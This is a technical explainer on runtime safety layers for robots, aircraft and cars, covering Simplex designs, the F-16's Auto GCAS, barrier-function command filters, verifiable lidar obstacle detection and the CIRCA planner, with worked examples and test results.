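Black-Box Simplex has the shortest list, but its check is harder to get right than it looks because it has to establish that the system will stay safe forever. In the robot study, the check requires the robots to keep their distance during the sequence and to finish with headings that don't cross when extended in straight lines. These conditions don't guarantee a safe distance afterward, although Mehmood and colleagues say they rule out later collisions. For example, a fast robot could finish the sequence behind a slower one, on a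 parallel line 0.1 to the side. It would then pass the slower robot at a distance of 0.1, below the limit of 1.7.

The aircraft check avoids this mistake by requiring the distance between every pair to have been increasing for several seconds. If two aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, the distance can't start to shrink again. The same test would fix the robot check. The mistake doesn't affect the induction, which assumes a correct check, but a reviewer of such a system should spend more time on the check than on either controller.

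Context-dependent regions rely on an estimate of the path's curvature, which the program gets by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. On the real robot it used 30 points on each side, because a shorter stretch was too sensitive to noise. But a long stretch can smooth away a sharp bend. The robot would then look up the region for a gentler path and switch away from the advanced controller too late.

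### Handing control back

A safety layer that never returns control leaves the advanced controller unused after its first mistake, but one that returns it too readily can chatter. Suppose the advanced controller keeps pushing the cart outwards and the backup pulls it back. If both switches happen at the same boundary, control may switch between them every 0.05 s. This is safe within the model because each switch has passed the test, but it makes the motion rough and wears out the motor.

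Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new sequence passes the check, even if the module rejected the previous one. This let the twelve robots reach their targets despite ten rejections.

In Jäger and colleagues' system, the advanced controller loses control when the predicted state leaves the large recoverable region and regains it only when the robot is inside the small ellipsoid around the path. Requiring the robot to go further in, to 90% or 80% of the ellipsoid's threshold, made no systematic difference in simulation, probably because the two boundaries were already far apart. The system also can't switch between backups indefinitely, since during a recovery it may only change to a faster one.

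A wide gap prevents rapid chatter, but an advanced controller with a lasting fault can still regain control near the path, drive the robot out again and trigger another recovery. On the gentlest circle, with a half-second prediction, the real robot switched to a backup 25 to 28 times in each configuration, although the team injected only five to ten faults. Some of these switches may have been false alarms, and the published counts don't distinguish them from repeated failures. A designer could limit the number of returns and, once that limit is reached, keep the backup in control until someone has inspected the advanced controller.

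## Aircraft ground-collision avoidance: taking over or correcting commands

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety layer that has been in regular service on the F-16 fighter since 2014. It repeatedly simulates a recovery manoeuvre during flight, and takes control from the pilot when that recovery is about to become impossible. The pilot fills the role of the planner, and nobody can verify that a pilot will stay conscious.

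In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

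### Predicting the recovery

Flying a working aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters in 2012, when *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues) described a system to prevent it. Earlier F-16s had visual and spoken warnings, but distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilots missed them. Extra training did not help, and experienced pilots crashed this way as often as others.

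The automatic recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. On each pass, one program uses the aircraft's present speed and attitude to predict the path of this manoeuvre. A second program uses the GPS position to select a fan-shaped area from a stored elevation map. The fan leans into a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The program divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. This is conservative, because the program treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it were straight ahead.

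A third program lays the predicted path over this terrain profile, with a safety buffer. If the two touch, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* adds that the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, and a disoriented pilot can start it by hand.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots, so it descends at about 480 feet per second. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft loses 480 feet before it starts to pull up. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull, leaving 4 g to bend the path into an arc with a radius of v²/(4g), or about 3,500 feet. Levelling out from 45 degrees takes 29% of that radius, about 1,040 feet. The system therefore has to act roughly 1,500 feet above the ground, plus the buffer.

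### Avoiding needless interventions

A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery. If the pilot in this dive needs two seconds to react, the warning must sound at about 2,500 feet.

In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated its timing. Based on the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, which in the example is below about 2,200 feet. The warning at 2,500 feet would interrupt an alert pilot who was about to pull up anyway, and Griffin and colleagues say that pilots learned to ignore warnings of this kind. The automatic system can act later than a warning because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time.

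Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might violate either of the first two, the system becomes inactive. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for an avoidance manoeuvre, or if a component it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

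It makes sense to rank preventing collisions last because pilots can switch the system off, which leaves them without its protection. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection but fewer interruptions.

The software that moves the controls runs on the redundant flight computer and must meet flight-safety certification standards. The map and the prediction may run on ordinary onboard computers, because monitors in the flight control system check that they are working properly before allowing a recovery. It is reasonable for the system to become inactive after a fault when a pilot is normally flying the aircraft, but under an unverified autonomous planner this would leave the aircraft unprotected.

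### 13 pilots and 12 aircraft

The flight tests, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The rule of thumb applied to the lunar rover's laser puts the true failure rate below about 0.2% at 95% confidence, for conditions like those tested.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave that figure in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

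Each count of saves depends on judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, whose version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft by hand.

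The Air Force Research Laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this type. The National Guard quotes a NASA test director who gave the same figure and said the team based its tests on past fighter accidents. The 98% is therefore evidence about kinds of accident that had already happened, not a success rate measured in service, which would require knowing how often the system should have acted and didn't.

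The stored map shows terrain but not other aircraft, so a separate system, which chooses among nine manoeuvres, deals with mid-air collisions. Many F-16s also went years without Auto GCAS. About 1,400 older ones had analogue flight computers with no software to modify, so engineers designed digital modules to fit into spare slots. Taiwan did not yet have the system when one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan then pressed the US Air Force to speed up the work, and that new flight software went into testing in July. In May, the US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system on its own F-16s, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

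### Explicit and implicit monitoring

Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor explicit if engineers compute the recoverable region in advance and the program only checks whether the state lies inside it. The original Simplex design, for example, used an ellipse for the cart. An implicit monitor simulates the backup from the current state, as Auto GCAS and online reachability do.

For a robot approaching a wall, the explicit check tests whether the distance is at least v²/(2a). The implicit check simulates the braking step by step and tests whether the robot stops in time. For a robot braking from 2 m/s at 0.5 m/s², the simulation takes 40 steps of 0.1 s to reach the same answer. The formula is better here, but an explicit check for an F-16 would need a stored answer for every combination of speed, attitude and surrounding terrain. With an implicit check, engineers can extend the system to a new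 country by loading another map.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the two kinds of monitor usually work together, as in online reachability, where the prediction can stop once it lies inside a region already proved safe. Simulations must also use short time steps. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers 68 feet in 0.1 s, and a simulation that checks only the end of each step needs a buffer for what happens between checks.

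### Deriving a command filter

Auto GCAS switches, replacing the pilot's command with a complete manoeuvre. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters based on a control barrier function, a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive inside a recoverable region and negative outside it. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

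where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. Deep inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all.

To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). The rate of change of the product is (dh/dt + αh)·e^(αt), which the condition keeps from being negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, h(0), and so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

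If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

Now take a robot at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v. The command u is an acceleration, negative for braking, and the strongest braking is a. Stopping takes v²/(2a), so a suitable function is the clear distance that would remain after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2a).

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u. This gives

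dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

The filter passes on the planner's command if it is within this limit. Otherwise it sends the limit, which is the smallest possible change. The limit is −a, or full braking, at h = 0 and is less strict for any larger h, so the filter never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver.

The simpler choice h = d would not work. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the condition would place no limit on the acceleration. The speed could grow until the brakes were too weak to prevent a crash.

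With a = 0.5 m/s², α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter sends these accelerations, in m/s²:

| Distance to wall | h | Planner commands +0.5 | Planner commands 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4 m | +0.50 | 0 |
| 7 m | 3 m | +0.25 | 0 |
| 6 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m | 1 m | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 m | 0 m | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the planner keeps commanding constant speed, the filter begins to brake 6 m from the wall. The braking reaches about 0.30 m/s² after one second and 0.41 m/s² after two. After a little over five seconds, the robot has almost stopped, about a centimetre from the wall. An ideal switch would leave the planner in control until 4 m and then brake at the full 0.5 m/s² for four seconds.

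A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 4, the filter would begin to brake this robot at 4.5 m. The proof assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but a computer updates it only once per cycle. Suppose α = 10, a cycle lasts 0.2 s, and the robot is moving at 2 m/s with h = 0.2 m. The limit on u is zero, so the robot may hold its speed for one more cycle. It travels 0.4 m, h falls to −0.2 m, and the brakes can no longer prevent a crash. With α = 1, the filter would brake at 0.45 m/s² in that state, and h would stay positive.

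### Switching compared with filtering

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods, each with an explicit and an implicit monitor, on a vehicle whose planner always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. Both switches jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while both filters changed the command gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the obstacle. Smoother commands wear motors less and are more comfortable for passengers.

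Hobbs and colleagues call filters minimally invasive. This is true of the size of each correction once the designer has chosen h and α, but a filter also intervenes earlier than a switch. In the wall example it starts braking 2 m before the switch would, and would needlessly slow a planner that meant to turn away at 5 m. A pilot on a low-level flight would probably consider such early corrections interference. A late, complete and familiar manoeuvre suits Auto GCAS better, even though it is rougher.

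The two methods also differ in how much they compute and in what has to be correct.

| Design | Work in each cycle | Must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | check the region | region, backup |
| Implicit switch | simulate the backup | simulation, safe end state |
| Explicit filter | solve for the nearest safe command | h, its rate of change, solver |
| Implicit filter | simulate the backup and its sensitivity, then solve | simulation, safe end state, sensitivities, solver |

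The robot finds the nearest safe command by evaluating one formula. A vehicle that can both steer and brake has several commands to adjust together, so its program must solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle. An implicit filter must also calculate how a small change in the current state would alter each later point of the simulated backup. For a model with 12 variables, this adds 144 equations to the simulation.

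In theory, an explicit filter is the only one of the four that works without a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup for cases where the solver finds no safe command, which can happen if a gust or a modelling error pushes the system outside the region.

A filter still needs accurate measurements. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and its speed sensor reads 10% low, a switch calculates a stopping distance of 3.24 m instead of 4 m, so it brakes too late and the robot hits the wall at 0.87 m/s. With the α = 1 filter and the same false reading, the robot also hits the wall, but at about 0.6 m/s because the filter starts braking earlier.

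## Safety layers that depend on learned or incomplete sensing

A safety layer brakes too late if it measures the speed as 10% lower than it is, and doesn't brake at all if it never detects the obstacle. Self-driving cars usually detect obstacles with neural networks, which are too large to verify. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that if perception misses a pedestrian, all the later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a wrong description of the scene.

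*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews official investigations of four fatal crashes. In three, the car's software did not detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

### Perception Simplex: a second, simpler detector

Perception Simplex checks the neural network with a second obstacle detector that is simple enough to analyse. This detector doesn't have to recognise objects, because the car must avoid them whatever they are. It may underestimate an obstacle's distance, since that only causes early braking, but it must not overestimate the distance by more than a known maximum.

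The detector uses lidar, a laser scanner that sends out beams at many heights. An existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, separates the ground from obstacles. In each direction, it starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope between each laser point and the next one up. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

This always works for an upright obstacle that two beams hit. Let s be the slope from the last ground point to the lower obstacle point. The slope between the two obstacle points is 90°, so the slope changes first by s and then by 90° − s. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more.

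The beams spread out with distance, so a more distant obstacle has to be taller for two beams to hit it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) introduced the resulting rule: the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the scanner and how high it sits on the car. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the rule to an air taxi.

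The rule holds only if every beam returns from the first solid thing it meets, which excludes glass and thick smoke. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a 100 m scanner would reach 1 m in dense fog. The proof covers only the step that separates ground from obstacles. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and a mistake there could still delete a real obstacle.

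### From detection range to a speed limit

Let D be the distance at which the detector is certain to find an obstacle, minus a safety margin. If the car reacts within a time L and brakes at a rate a, it can stop in time when v·L + v²/(2a) is at most D. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For an obstacle 0.75 m high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 ms, Bansal and colleagues obtained a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This implies a D of 21 m, although the simulated scanner reached 100 m. The 10 ms delay is too short, because the longest running times they measured for the safety layer's programs add up to 48 ms, which lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. If the car also has to wait up to 0.1 s for the next scan, the limit falls to 16.7 m/s.

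The safety layer compares the obstacles that the two detectors find. It brakes if the neural network has missed one that the car might hit before it could stop. If the network has detected the obstacle, the safety layer leaves the decision to the planner, even when a collision is coming. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting it may be better than swerving into other cars, and the safety layer can't determine which is better. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not bad decisions about detected ones. It assumes that the obstacle is standing still or moving away.

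Bansal and colleagues ran the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. An automatic comparison marked 163 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk as missed. The team inspected those 163 by hand and concluded that 153 had inaccurate labels and that the detector had found the other 10 but split them into pieces, so it had missed none. If the 7,565 obstacles were independent, the rule of thumb used for the lunar rover's laser would put the miss rate below 0.04%. But many of them are the same object in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker.

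Perception Simplex was also tested in 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. In a third of them, the vehicle was hidden from the planner. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex then did as well as a car that braked fully from the start. At higher speeds, it collided more often.

### Synergistic Simplex: using the network's lane markings

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

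Before it brakes, the safety layer sends the missed obstacle's position to the planner and requests a new command. The car follows the new command if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. This can't weaken the guarantee, because the car still carries out only the braking command or commands that have passed the check.

Passing information the other way, to the safety layer, needs more care, and certification standards normally forbid it. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

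Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the original guarantee, which is only that a missed obstacle cannot cause a crash by itself. The guarantee holds when the lane boundaries are right, because the safety layer then sorts obstacles correctly. With wrong boundaries, the car might drift into oncoming traffic, but Perception Simplex never protected against that failure.

Synergistic Simplex keeps the same guarantee as Perception Simplex, but its crash risk can be higher when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault causes a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time if the safety layer doesn't catch it, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur at once, their formulas give a crash probability of 60% without a safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 40% with Synergistic Simplex.

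The safety layer must not rely on any function that feeds the network's obstacle detector. For example, if a program that cleans the sensor data deletes a parked truck, a safety layer that uses the same program will miss the truck too. Bansal and colleagues count lane detection as independent because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. In their test system, however, one end-to-end network produced both outputs. If the two outputs share the network's early stages, a fault there could both hide an obstacle and misplace the lane.

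The tests of the lane information used a simulator without other traffic, with ten runs per design in each scenario. In every run, the planner acted as though the obstacle were not there.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

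The car never hit the obstacle in the next lane. A run ended if the safety layer stopped the car, so the last column counts only trips without an emergency stop and leaves out any the car could have finished after stopping. The network in this simulator couldn't take the position of a missed obstacle as input, so the team tested that link separately with a different planner. When the obstacle was in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes by changing lanes early enough.

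### A pendulum and a rover with neural controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two physical systems controlled by neural networks. In both, a hypervisor ran the network and the safety layer in isolated operating systems on the same computer. The network could reach the motors only through the safety layer.

The pendulum is a rod balanced on the end of a rotating arm. The safety layer measures both angles, calculates how fast they are changing, and combines the four values into an index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid of states from which the backup, a simple linear controller, should be able to recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network once the index falls below 0.1. The safety layer also checks that the network's commands arrive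 on time. In one test, the network responded to a push by driving the pendulum towards instability, and the backup restored its balance.

In 10,000 measurements, sending a state to the network and getting a command back took at most 3.98 ms of the 4 ms cycle. To save computation, the switching rule tests the present state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen, probably because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, but they recommend designing for the possibility.

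Unlike the pendulum's state, which four numbers describe completely, the situations a rover might meet in a corridor can't be reduced to a short list of numbers. The rover's safety layer therefore monitors lidar distances ahead and 45° to each side. As an obstacle gets closer, the layer limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The team set the distances that trigger each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

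The zones stopped the rover in front of a wall even when the controller commanded its top speed of about 3 m/s. When the team threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the safety layer triggered a stop within one 100 ms scan, in which a rover at top speed would travel 30 cm. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the safety layer slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished the 20 m course without an emergency stop.

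Protection at the sides is weaker. The corridor is only about two metres wide, so the team kept the side zones small to avoid constant stops. They consider this safe because the network never commands more than 1 m/s. The safety layer therefore depends on a speed limit in the network it is supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

### When can a designer replace the planner freely?

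Engineers retrain neural networks often, so they hope the safety case needs to cover only the gate, the part of the safety layer that admits or rejects commands. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is justified.

Their argument starts with a common way of certifying a gate, which is to show that it wrongly admits any given unsafe command with a probability of at most, say, 5%. But many modern planners propose a command, and if the gate rejects it, they try another. Suppose a robot stands at a ledge and all ten routes its planner can propose are unsafe. If the gate's errors on the ten routes are independent, it admits at least one of them with probability

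1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With fifty routes the probability is 0.92. Retrying is enough to cause this, even if the planner isn't malicious. If the gate's errors always coincide, retrying adds no risk, but the designer can't tell from the 5% figure which case applies.

The remedy is to certify the whole set of commands that the gate would admit at a given moment, so that the probability of the set containing any unsafe command is small. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to limit the risk of carrying out an unsafe command, whatever the planner. It is necessary because some planner will pick an unsafe command if the set contains one, and sufficient because no planner can pick a command outside the set.

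For example, the robot moving at 2 m/s must start braking 4.6 m from a wall. Its sensor estimates with 95% confidence that the wall is between 4.4 and 5.0 m away. The gate admits only commands that are safe at every distance in this range, so it rejects "keep going". The planner may propose fifty variations, but the gate checks them all against the same range. The gate can admit an unsafe command only if the wall is closer than 4.4 m, and retrying doesn't make that more likely.

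Keeping the robot safe for a whole run also requires that the planner have no other way to reach the motors, and that the designer have shown in advance that the backup works, except with a small probability η. The range of states the sensor reports must contain the true state throughout the run, except with a small probability Γ. If the gate's calculation involves no randomness, the total risk is at most Γ + η, and neither term depends on the planner. Classic Simplex is the special case with one command per cycle and an exactly known state.

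The condition on the sensors is the hardest to meet. It must hold for all the variables at once, and thirteen independent 95% ranges are all correct only 51% of the time. It must also hold for every planner, but a new planner may take the robot to places where a learned sensor makes more mistakes. Wan and colleagues warn that error ranges calibrated on one controller's trajectories don't automatically apply to another's. A geometric bound like the one in Perception Simplex is better in this respect because it doesn't depend on the planner.

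Their analysis also applies to Synergistic Simplex. Information from an unverified component is harmless if it can only remove commands from the admitted set. Lane information adds commands, because it lets the car drive past obstacles that would otherwise make it brake. The lane detector therefore belongs in the safety case, and engineers who retrain the network have to check its lane detection again. They don't have to recheck the link used to request a new command from the planner, because the gate checks the command the planner returns.

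### What no gate can do

Some situations look identical to the sensors but require different decisions. Suppose a robot's laser can't distinguish a closed glass door from an open doorway. Let α be the probability that the gate admits "drive on" when the door is closed, and β the probability that it refuses when the door is open. Let δ measure how well the sensors distinguish the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Wan and colleagues prove that

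α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With the laser alone, δ = 0. A gate that lets the robot through 90% of open doorways has β = 0.1, so it must also let it drive into at least 90% of closed doors. Adding a sonar that raises δ to 0.8 would reduce this minimum to 10%.

The designer can avoid the dilemma by banning glass doors from the site, or by allowing only commands that are safe in both cases, such as turning around. If no such command exists, the backup has to take over.

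### Counting fallbacks as well as collisions

Under these conditions a bad planner can't make the robot less safe, but the gate will reject more of its commands and the backup will take over more often. A collision rate doesn't measure these interventions, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes that developers always report how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides. In the paper's system, the robot falls back when a safety layer rejects every candidate command. The robot first stops, then backs up, replans or asks a person for help if necessary.

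They tested nine configurations on simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 600 attempts each. Some used a learned model to rank the candidate commands, and some used a safety layer that checks, among other things, that the robot can still stop. The table gives five of the nine configurations.

| Configuration | Success | Collisions | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer or ranking | 54% | 18% | 0% |
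| Safety layer only | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| Safety layer, random choice of command | 31% | 7% | 12% |
| Safety layer and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 8% |

A system that chooses commands at random behind a safety layer has fewer collisions than one that ranks commands without a safety layer, but it rarely finishes its task and often resorts to its fallback.

Adding the ranking to the safety layer reduced fallbacks from 11% to 8%, although this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The combination's gain in success over the safety layer alone is more convincing (p ≈ 0.014), but its gain over ranking alone is less so (p ≈ 0.29). Zhong and colleagues count fallbacks per attempt, which suits short tasks of similar length. For a delivery robot or a car, a rate per kilometre or per hour would be easier to compare.

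## CIRCA: a planner that writes guaranteed reaction plans

In CIRCA (the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture), the planner writes the safety layer's program while the machine is running, whereas in the designs described so far, engineers build the safety layer before the machine starts work. The planner chooses a set of reactions for the current stage of the task, proves within a model that they will prevent failure, and sends them to a separate processor to run. When the task reaches the next stage, the planner writes another set.

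CIRCA comes from the University of Michigan. In *Integrating Intelligence and Real-Time Control into Manufacturing Systems*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin mention two prototypes. One drove a small mobile robot through the hallways of their building, and the other controlled a simulated robot arm.

The arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. Each part stays at the end of the belt until the next one arrives and pushes it off. The parts may be fragile or explosive, so a dropped part counts as a failure. An emergency light may come on at any moment, and the arm then has 30 seconds to press a button beside it. The parts have several shapes, and each shape needs its own packing method. At first the system has a method only for squares. Finding a method for a new shape takes a search of unpredictable length, which must not delay the button press.

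### Planning without deadlines

Musliner and colleagues want CIRCA to be intelligent "about real-time" rather than "in real-time". A system that is intelligent in real time must finish its planning before each deadline. CIRCA's planner only reasons about deadlines, and simpler code meets them. Like an engineer, the planner designs a control system from a description of the machine and its surroundings.

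CIRCA has three parts. The AI subsystem is the planner. The scheduler arranges the chosen reactions in a repeating order that meets their timing requirements. The real-time subsystem, which is the safety layer, runs them. All three can work at once, so the real-time subsystem runs one plan while the others prepare the next.

If a triangular part arrives before the planner has a packing method for triangles, the real-time subsystem puts the part on a nearby table and notifies the planner. The planner then searches for a method while the arm keeps clearing the belt and monitoring the light. If the table fills up, the arm's reactions stop the belt. Slow planning can therefore delay packing but can't cause the arm to drop a part.

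This works because CIRCA separates two kinds of goal. Control-level goals, such as catching every part or avoiding a collision, have hard deadlines that usually come from physics. Task-level goals, such as packing the box, are worth pursuing but may fail. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part to the box, the arm may leave the part on the table. Some task-level goals have deadlines too, but these are negotiable. For example, a mobile robot that is late to meet another robot can arrange a new time.

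### Test-action pairs

Each reaction is a test-action pair, made up of a condition to check and an action to take if the condition is true. One pair for the arm tests whether the gripper is holding a rectangular part and, if so, places the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5, so the worst-case execution time is 2.7 seconds. The planner calculated that this pair must run at least once every 11.2 seconds, or the arm may still be busy with one part when the next arrives.

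The real-time subsystem runs the pairs in a fixed cycle. If a test is false, the time reserved for its action becomes free. The subsystem can then use that time to run pairs from a list of optional reactions, if their worst-case times fit. These optional pairs are not guaranteed.

Communication also happens inside test-action pairs. One pair reads a small, fixed amount of the next plan at a time, and if no data has arrived, it continues without waiting. The planner therefore can't delay the real-time subsystem by sending a long message or by sending nothing.

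The real-time subsystem accepts no interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current work to deal with something urgent. In the 1993 doctoral thesis *CIRCA*, Musliner explains that a stream of high-priority interrupts could delay a less urgent response indefinitely. The subsystem instead checks for each condition on a schedule, which is slower but has a known worst-case response time. The fastest possible schedule responds in about 70 microseconds, whereas one real-time operating system can respond to an interrupt in 6 microseconds, but the difference hardly matters for an arm whose deadlines are several seconds long.

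The arm's prototype ran under Unix, an operating system that may suspend a program at any time to run others, so it could not strictly enforce the timing that the guarantees depend on. The experiments show that CIRCA can produce plans and schedules and carry them out in simulation, but they do not show that the prototype would always have met its deadlines. In 1995 Musliner and colleagues were moving the real-time subsystem to an operating system with predictable timing.

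### States and transitions

The planner models the world as a graph of states. Each state lists the features that matter, such as whether the gripper holds a part and whether the light is on. A single failure state stands for everything that must never happen. An ongoing process is also a feature, so while the arm is moving towards the box, the world stays in one state until the arm arrives or something else changes.

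Each transition leads from one state to another and has a minimum and a maximum delay after the system enters a state. The model has three kinds of transition.

| Transition | Example | Minimum delay | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | the light comes on | zero | none, may never happen |
| Temporal | the 30 seconds run out | set by the process | none, may never happen |
| Action | the arm presses the button | shortest execution time | P + w |

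P is the longest interval between the starts of two successive runs of the test-action pair, and w is the pair's worst-case execution time. The maximum delay is P + w because the light may come on just after a run has read its sensors at the start of its test. That run misses the light. The next run may start almost P seconds after that one started, and it may need all of w before its action takes effect. For the placing action, the maximum delay is 11.2 + 2.7 = 13.9 seconds, so a rectangular part that the arm has just grasped will be in the box within that time unless something more urgent intervenes.

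The model contains no probabilities, because a guarantee has to cover unlikely events as fully as likely ones. The planner also never assumes that an event or a temporal transition will happen. For example, it must prepare for the light coming on, but it can't rely on the light going off by itself to keep a plan safe.

### The preemption proof

Suppose that a state has a temporal transition to failure with a minimum delay of d, and that the planner assigns an action to this state. If

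P + w < d,

the action always takes the system out of the state before the failure can happen. The action is then said to preempt the failure, and the planner can delete the transition to failure from the graph.

After deleting a transition, the planner removes every state that can no longer be reached from a starting state, along with all the transitions out of it. This may make more states unreachable, so the planner repeats the step until nothing changes.

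The plan is safe if the failure state has disappeared and no remaining transition leads out of the set of states the plan covers. The system starts in the set, and every transition that can still happen from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, so by induction the system never leaves. Musliner and colleagues call such a set a safely-controlled set of states. It plays the same role as the recoverable region in Simplex, and the cycle of reactions plays the role of the backup controller.

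The induction has no time limit, so the planner needs no deadline. The current plan protects the arm for as long as the planner takes to find the next one, even if that is a week.

No action can preempt an event, because an event's minimum delay is zero. If the light coming on were itself the failure, no plan could prevent it. CIRCA can therefore give guarantees only where some minimum time always passes between the first sign of danger and the failure.

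### Thirty seconds to press a button

Pressing the emergency button takes 3.5 seconds. If the arm is empty and free to move, the condition P + 3.5 < 30 means the pair must run more often than once every 26.5 seconds, ignoring the short time its test takes.

If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm has to halt, put the part on the table and then press the button. The first two actions lead to new states, but the light is still on, so each new state has its own transition to failure. The minimum delay of each transition is shorter than 30 seconds because time has already passed in the earlier states. Musliner and colleagues call these dependent temporal transitions. If halting has period P₁ and worst-case time w₁, the time left after it is 30 − P₁ − w₁. The values of P + w for all three actions must therefore add up to less than 30 seconds.

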